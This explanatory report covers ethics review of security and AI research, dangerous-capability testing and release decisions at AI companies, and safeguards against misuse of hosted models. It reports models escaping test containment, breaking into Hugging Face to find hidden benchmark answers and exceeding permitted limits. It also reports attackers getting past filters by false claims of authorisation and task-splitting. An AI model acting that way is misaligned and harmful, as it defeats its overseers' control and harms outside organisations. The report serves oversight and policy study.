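Most of the 54 papers appeared before security conferences tightened their rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, IEEE EuroS&P, ACM CCS, NDSS and ACM AsiaCCS. All six reserve the right to reject a paper whose authors have not dealt with ethics adequately, but their requirements differ.

| What authors must provide | Conferences that always require it | Conferences that encourage it or require it in some cases |
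|---|---|---|
| A separate ethics section | 2 | 2 |
| An analysis of benefits and harms | 3 | 2 |
| Measures to reduce harm | 1 | 3 |
| A discussion of dual use or misuse | 0 | 2 |

USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify who could be affected, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the harms or, if they did not, list the remaining risks. An author can therefore comply by disclosing a danger without reducing it, though the disclosure at least gives reviewers something specific to object to. Happe and Cito expect that researchers may still recognise the potential for misuse without reducing it under the new rules, since conferences can check a document more easily than a safeguard.

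Strict enforcement gets people to write ethics sections. When USENIX Security made them compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said writing about ethics helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought about ethics more than for any other conference. Yet two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. One former chair said almost everyone hated the new rule. Several interviewees complained that guidelines changed from year to year, and one knew of a paper that a leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

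The threat of rejection can still influence researchers. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers only on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one outright. A former security chair told Hantke and colleagues that without such rejections, people inclined to act unethically would have no reason to stop. But by this stage the authors have usually collected the data and built the system. A conference can deny them a prestigious publication, which may deter them next time, but it can't undo an experiment. The separate decision about whether and how to publish a risky finding may come too late if the code is already online.

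### What university boards do not review

University researchers may already need to have a project reviewed by an ethics board before they start. In the United States this is the institutional review board (IRB), which grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. An IRB protects the people who take part in a study, so it usually does not review work that has no participants, such as training a model on satellite images or writing a program that finds flaws in software.

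The restriction is deliberate. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation that governs these boards, they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A reasonable argument for this is that almost any knowledge could cause harm eventually, so a board with unlimited scope could block nearly any study. But the restriction also means a board can approve a study as safe for its participants without anyone having asked whether a hostile government could use the results.

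A dispute over the Linux operating system shows how much can fall outside a board's remit. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, without their consent, to test whether it would get through. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt et al., 2025) reports that conference reviewers advised the researchers to consult their IRB, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. A leading security conference accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Conferences began setting up their own ethics panels soon afterwards, partly in response.

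Boards also often lack people who understand computer security, and in many countries researchers have no board to consult. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. Authors who discussed ethics still tended to write about board approval, along with protecting participants and responsibly reporting software flaws. They rarely weighed the harms of the research against its benefits.

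*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests that researchers without a board could ask someone outside the project to question them about its risks, or that a conference could recruit a pool of experts for them to consult. It also recommends that authors remain responsible for their research even after a board has approved it, since they may know of dangers that the board missed. Voluntary advice may go unused, though. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had offered ethics advice to authors and closed, partly because few people used it. They thought that the authors who most needed advice might not have realised it.

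### Review before the money arrives

Many of these problems would be smaller if review came earlier, when projects are easier to change. In a biosecurity discussion published by the US National Academies, the virologist Michael Imperiale called the publication stage "way too late" to stop risky work. Research funders are well placed to act sooner because they can withhold money from any applicant, including those who see no ethical problem. But Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that funders tend to ask applicants about public benefit, which gives them little incentive to mention harm.

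In 2020, Stanford University began testing a different arrangement, the Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who designed and ran it, describe it in *ESR* (2021). Applicants for grants from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI add a statement of a page or more to their proposals. The statement describes the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, proposes principles for reducing those risks, and explains how the applicants will apply the principles.

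The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel, at least one of them from outside the applicant's field, then read each proposal. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and send comments. If the panel is worried, the applicants have to reply, and the exchange can take several rounds. The institute releases the money only when the process is over. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

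In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a reply from all six applicants for large grants and ten of the 35 applicants for small ones, and it eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 small-grant cases, the panel raised an issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Dual use came up in ten of the applicants' statements and eight of the panel's responses.

In a survey after Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and the review's web page gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name something concrete that they had changed. One had rebuilt the project around privacy, and another had changed how the project dealt with privacy and dual use. Six more expected the review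 to shape work still at an early stage. One researcher said that the panel's comments might have led to changes if the data had not already been collected, which supports the case for reviewing early.

The review also gave people a reason to think ahead. One engineer recalled that the team set aside two hours to imagine bad uses of its technology because its members did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

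The cases that involved hostile states are less encouraging. One team was developing AI to analyse satellite images for environmental purposes, and recognised that authoritarian governments could use it for mass surveillance. The team argued that such governments already had the resources to collect data for their own models, and promised to work only on environmental applications. The panel replied that naming a malicious use does not prevent it and suggested further steps, but it recommended the grant without requiring an answer. The team's promise could not stop anyone else from adapting the published models.

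Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group. A few researchers had applied because they liked the idea of the review, so participants may have been unusually willing to change. The results also rest on what researchers said about their own projects, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared papers directly. The 58 per cent at Stanford and the 17 per cent at ICLR measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that early review works three times as well.

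Stanford has since expanded the programme. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. Deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61 per cent of the AI institute's projects. The letter does not update the figure for how many projects changed, so the survey and interviews from the first year remain the main evidence of an effect.

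It does describe one case directly relevant to weapons. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the review's instructions made them realise that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate and nobody who could tell them what measures would be enough. They went back to the panel for help, which led Stanford to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. David Magnus, who co-leads the review, told Stanford HAI that the project arose because researchers kept asking how to reduce such risks.

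When review happens early, researchers know less about what they will produce, and a harmless proposal can lead to a dangerous result two years later. Stanford therefore looks at each project again in its annual grant report, and conference reviewers could still catch some of the problems the funder missed. A better test of early review would randomly assign funded projects to it or to the usual procedure, then have outsiders compare the finished work without knowing which review each project had received. They would need to check how useful the work was to an attacker as well as how the authors described it.

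Ethics reviews can be done on a large scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed every proposal it was considering for funding. Research in industry is harder to reach. About 39 per cent of the NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one author from industry, and a company that pays for its own research does not need a grant from Stanford or the European Union, nor does it have to submit its work to a conference. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make their own resources, such as new staff positions, depend on a similar review. The company would then be both the applicant and the funder, and could waive the condition whenever it became inconvenient.

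## Does testing models for dangerous abilities change what companies release?

Tests have changed what some companies release, mostly by leading them to add protections and occasionally by making them wait. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model that might be dangerously good at hacking. But each company chooses which threats to test for, runs most of the tests, decides which results count as dangerous, and can rewrite the rules, which it publishes in its frontier safety framework.

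### From a threat to a decision

Companies first choose which threats their testing frameworks cover, and no test result can trigger a response to a threat that the framework leaves out. The leading companies concentrate on abilities that could contribute to mass deaths or to a loss of control over AI, such as help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion and left political manipulation to its usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list that September. OpenAI's omission matters because political misuse most worried the experts whom Boulanin and colleagues asked.

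Staff then set a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain one. Someone has to turn "significantly" into a score. If the score is set too high, the company will release a dangerous model, and setting it too low denies biologists a useful tool without improving safety.

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous abilities is to give it a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. A benchmark like this measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

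A model's behaviour can also make its test scores misleading. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Scientific American reported that it was looking for the hidden answers to a benchmark. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

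Red-teaming comes closer to real misuse, since the testers try to get harmful help out of the model. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its filters. It also set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious weaknesses in its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all those outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system. Anthropic itself judged the system against the results of bounties run between April and September. Red-teaming is better at revealing weaknesses than at showing that none remain, because a state intelligence service can spend more time and money on an attack than the testers did.

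An uplift study is more informative. It measures how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other resources available, so it needs a control group without the system. Researchers normally substitute a harmless task for the harmful one, so they can't be sure how well the result carries over.

Managers then decide whether to release the model and under what protections. The company usually describes the tests in a system card, a report published with the model, so outsiders learn about them too late to influence the decision. Tests before release can miss problems that appear only in long use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks, and they saw failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and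 then restored limited access.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet only, with AI tools blocked. The LLMs ran with the companies' safety filters off.

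Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. Three of their five tasks made up the core of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

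| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The gap in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), although the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. People with LLMs also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished, and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

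This result does not prove that the models were safe. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the LLM group would finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of finishing. For the core tasks alone, the data are compatible with LLMs raising the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

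The trial also had no group using the models with their filters on. It therefore gives a rough idea of how much help a perfect filter could have denied beginners in mid-2025, but does not measure how much a real filter denies. Companies have since replaced every model in the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, was one of two funders with a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

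### Why earlier studies found so little

Two trials from early 2024 shaped the belief that chatbots gave would-be attackers no real help. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND research institute had small teams plan a biological attack, some with an LLM and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

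Both studies measured work on paper, where results have since changed. In a planning trial Anthropic ran in 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tasks, and 47 with scientific backgrounds did the programming. Beginners with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The null results of 2024 are therefore out of date for planning and problem-solving, but the effect on laboratory work in 2025 was small or too uncertain to detect.

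Many biosecurity specialists expected this gap. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that past weapons programmes depended on well-organised teams and on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are learned by practice and hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. An attacker must also obtain materials, equip a laboratory and spread the agent. Hong and colleagues left the first two out of their trial. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because demonstrations teach hand skills better than text does.

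The argument has limits. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, far more than the researchers expected, which suggests that some tacit skills are easier to learn than specialists assume. Help with several obstacles can also compound. For example, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of four independent obstacles has a 0.8 per cent chance of success. An AI system that doubles the chance at one obstacle raises the total to 1.6 per cent, while one that doubles it at all four raises the total to 13 per cent. How many obstacles newer models help with therefore matters more than their score on any single test.

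### Who can say no

Sixteen companies pledged in Seoul in 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-testing non-profit METR, identifies many shared commitments, including to halt development if dangerous abilities arrive before suitable protections, to avoid understating what a model can do, and to arrange internal and external oversight. The companies differ more in what triggers these measures.

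| Company | What triggers action | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of ability | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The board, whose safety committee oversees the decisions |
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports, alongside thresholds for particular abilities | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
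| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold, set below a "critical capability level" | Internal governance councils | The leadership of Google and its parent company, Alphabet |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. This distinction is sensible because thieves can steal an unreleased model and, as the accidents of 2026 showed, a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's advice.

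The alert thresholds in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework are meant to be triggered while the company still has time to prepare a response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies more on explanation, with a public plan for improving safety, regular risk reports and rules for having outsiders review them. These reviewers can criticise the reasoning but have no veto.

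Everyone in the last two columns of the table has a stake in the company's success. Governments have begun to add requirements, and OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian law. The company still uses its older framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law.

### When a result changed the plan

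Test results affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed the company to release a model if it was far enough below the danger threshold or if stronger protections were in place. After the planning trial and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter filters and better security against theft. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology without definite proof that it could help a beginner cause severe harm.

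In both cases the tests changed the protections but apparently not the decision to release. The companies may have wanted stronger filters anyway, but the timing and their stated reasons make it likely that the test results contributed. This is good evidence of changed behaviour, the second of the four grades, but it does not show that the changes hindered attackers.

OpenAI went further with its model Astra. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities and was pausing some of the work. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

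OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a cheaper measure. But OpenAI gave both the test results and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down, so the tests were only part of the cause. The tests did lead directly to wider monitoring. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, where previously it had required this only for certain training and tests. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the result was a delay and tighter control. Companies have also limited some models to selected users after testing.

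A company can decide to protect a model and still fail to do so. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The danger is limited because contractors are a smaller group than the public and the company knows more about them, but 11 months is a long time not to notice that a central safeguard is missing.

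### When the threshold moved

Companies can also reduce the effect of a test result by changing the rule that says what it requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since it is very hard for a company to defend against its own skilled employees. But the timing makes it difficult to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or adjusting the standard to fit the security it already had.

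A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy. Earlier versions tied further development to safeguards that Anthropic promised to have in place. The new version separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the general promise to stop unilaterally if Anthropic's safeguards fell short. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, cautiously welcomed the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. It also warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

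By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions. Its August risk report lists updated thresholds for two abilities, automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has written that its measures may depend on what other developers adopt. This is understandable, because attackers blocked by one company's safeguards can switch to a rival's model. But if every company may relax its safeguards when one does, the least careful company could set the standard for all.

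Thresholds need to change because the first ones were guesses. Outsiders could judge the changes more easily if companies explained them before testing the next model and published that model's results against both the old and new thresholds.

### What outsiders can check

A long report, such as Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, does not by itself let readers check the conclusions. In a system card, a company might report that a model scored below an expert on a virology test without giving the experts' scores, the number of attempts allowed or the score it would have found worrying. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, to fix this for chemical and biological tests. Companies following it would explain which threat each test relates to, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how people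 performed, and how the results led to the conclusion. Good reporting makes weak tests easier to spot, but it does not improve them or prevent a company from releasing the model.

Outside testers can do more if they get access to a model before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known government tester. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such access, but notes that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on companies' goodwill.

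This proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A US official defended this as standard policy for American companies' new models.

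According to a report of 11 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the Trump administration withdrew the request, leaving American developers free to give Britain early access. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its access before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute still has no legal right to that access. This is itself a security problem for countries that depend on American models, because a decision in Washington can end their ability to inspect those models.

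### When the test causes the harm

To find out whether a model can hack, testers often remove its safeguards and tell it to break into something. In 2026 several of these tests reached real systems.

The most serious known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. During a hacking test inside OpenAI, models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American that letting the model get that far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, though he did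 not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

Outside testers had accidents too. OpenAI (2026) described an exercise at AISI, one of its testing partners, in which models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access to make the conditions realistic but had not told them exactly how they could use it. It found 19 cases in which models went beyond the permitted limits, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another company's models. The unauthorised actions included using real outside accounts and services. The institute discovered the activity three days after the test began and then contained it within about an hour.

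Models tested at Irregular, a security testing company, were not supposed to have internet access, but someone had configured the environment wrongly. A model then attacked a real website that happened to share its name with a fictional target. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, paused the tests and told those affected. Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations during tests. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes the company's assessment that "these incidents are serious". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that, after such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low".

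Testing a model in isolation on artificial targets may understate what it could do to a power company, but a realistic test puts other people's computers at risk. It makes sense to accept some loss of realism, at least until testers can reliably contain the models, because the hospitals or ministries a model might break into have not agreed to take part.

Under its August reforms, OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. This rule was tested on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another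 two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, scrapped the training run in question and planned a new one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the controls that followed, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises them in detail. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind several independent barriers, and keeps using teams of its strongest models to look for a way out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls security staff and stops the job automatically.

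Staff can also use one central system to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, and output stops if that system fails. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also wants a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a major training run is safe, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the full version as an aspiration.

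The 35-second limit is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the two figures measure different things. The limit counts from the order to stop, whereas in September most of the time passed between people learning of the problem and anyone stopping the model. The new system will help only if the automatic stop works or a person acts quickly. OpenAI constantly tries to break its own barriers, which is a better check than a written promise, but outsiders still depend on the company to report the results.

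Delays in reporting can turn an accident into a diplomatic problem. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records, but the authorities heard about the incident only in September. If Australian officials had discovered the intrusion first, they might reasonably have suspected a hostile state.

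## Do safeguards and monitoring stop people from misusing AI services?

Safeguards on AI services stop some people and slow others down, but determined attackers have repeatedly done damage before a company noticed them. Most people use the leading models through the developer's servers, so the developer can scan requests, block answers and close accounts. It can't do this when someone downloads a model and runs it privately.

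OpenAI and Anthropic assured Boulanin and colleagues that they detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. The threat reports that the two companies published in 2025 and 2026 show that they detected many cases, but often slowly.

### The layers around a hosted model

Developers train models to refuse some requests. They also run separate filters, often smaller AI models called classifiers, which scan what users ask and what the model answers. Other systems monitor accounts over time, because a series of harmless-looking requests can together help someone carry out an attack. Staff investigate the most suspicious accounts. The table gives a rough judgement of whom each safeguard is most likely to stop.

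| Safeguard | Whom it mainly stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Casual users who ask openly for something harmful | Users can lie about their purpose |
| Filters on requests and answers | People with little skill at getting around them | Harmful and legitimate requests can look identical |
| Identity and location checks | People who cannot obtain a false or borrowed account | Resellers and thieves supply other people's accounts |
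| Limits on the number or size of requests | Spammers and others who need large volumes | Attackers can spread the work over many accounts |
| Monitoring over time | Persistent attackers who split up their work | The company may notice only after the harm |
| Bans | People with no good alternative | Others come back or use another model |
| Sharing findings with companies and governments | Attackers who move from one service to another | It helps only if the recipients act |

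Sometimes the first checks are enough to keep an attacker off a service. In October 2024, a North Korean group known for attacking software developers through fake job offers created four Claude accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), automated checks immediately banned two of them, and the group then abandoned the others without sending a single request. The group carried on without Claude, developing new malware and compromising more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. The checks kept the group from using Claude, but there is no sign that they protected any of the developers it targeted.

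### Three operations that got through

The criminal behind the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 got much further. The attacker used Claude Code, which can write and run programs, and falsely told it that the work was authorised security testing. In one month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker stole patient information, bank details and export-controlled defence documents, then threatened to publish them. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

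Anthropic's investigators found this attacker through an ad hoc search. The company banned the accounts, gave technical details to partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. These steps may have helped catch later attackers, but they could not recover the stolen data. Anthropic did not report whether any victim paid.

The next month, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

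Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted authorities and affected organisations. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. There was also evidence that it had handed lasting access to other teams, which banning Claude accounts could not remove. Claude also hindered the attackers by sometimes inventing results, including passwords that did not work. This was a flaw in the model rather than a safeguard, so it should protect targets less as models become more reliable.

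The third case, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), involves a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. Its members used Claude Code instead of software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the cell hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions, and some requests got through.

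The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the cell's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to governments and companies. It has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. The blocks probably slowed the cell down, and the ban ended its access to Claude, but it kept the simulation tools it had already built, which run offline without Claude.

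A Chinese group used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have compromised telecommunications providers and government databases. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that another group, whose methods resembled those of Russian state espionage, had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The second group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

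### What people do after a ban

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

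Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developers also built a system that used a competitor's more permissive model for questions Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

This is unusually direct evidence of substitution. Companies normally see only that a banned user has gone, but here Anthropic could see the workaround being built. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes similar behaviour by an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different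 models at different stages of their work. These reports don't show how common substitution is, because people who gave up after a ban would not appear in them.

People can avoid account checks by using stolen API keys. Many businesses use a model through an API key, a kind of password that lets their software send requests. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political activist collected keys that their owners had accidentally exposed and used them to run a month-long hacking campaign. The campaign had 42 targets, including European political parties and media, and the activist broke into at least 14. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners, who also paid for them, so checking the owners' identities would not have revealed the activist. AI companies therefore also need to notice when a customer's account is used in unusual ways, and customers need to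 protect their keys.

In one case, Anthropic's filters limited the help its models gave to a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments to adapt a dangerous strain of bird flu to mammals. The filters blocked that subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weak ones. Anthropic judged that these had provided mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have given. This evidence rests on the company's own assessment, and the researcher may also have used other companies' models.

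Anthropic also reported that only one of its 2026 cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its most capable model families, Fable and Mythos. These models have stricter safeguards, which may have kept misusers away, but some misuse may also have gone undetected.

### Propaganda that mostly went unread

Safeguards against influence operations are harder to assess, because most propaganda would fail even if nobody intervened. Anthropic described nine such operations in 2026 and found that most of the content attracted little or no genuine interest. A French advertising agency, for example, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says it stopped the network before the sites built a real audience. But the network had already published thousands of articles that hardly anyone read, so the ban may have prevented very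 little.

In an operation in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare broadcasts for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up. The station helped the operation reach more people. Anthropic began investigating because of a tip from researchers who follow Wagner, rather than an alert from its own monitoring. The operator also wanted Claude to name real individuals as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have protected people, and the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead.

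OpenAI disclosed its most far-reaching case in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Specialists rate such campaigns from one to six by how far they spread. This was the first category-five operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the operators hid their location.

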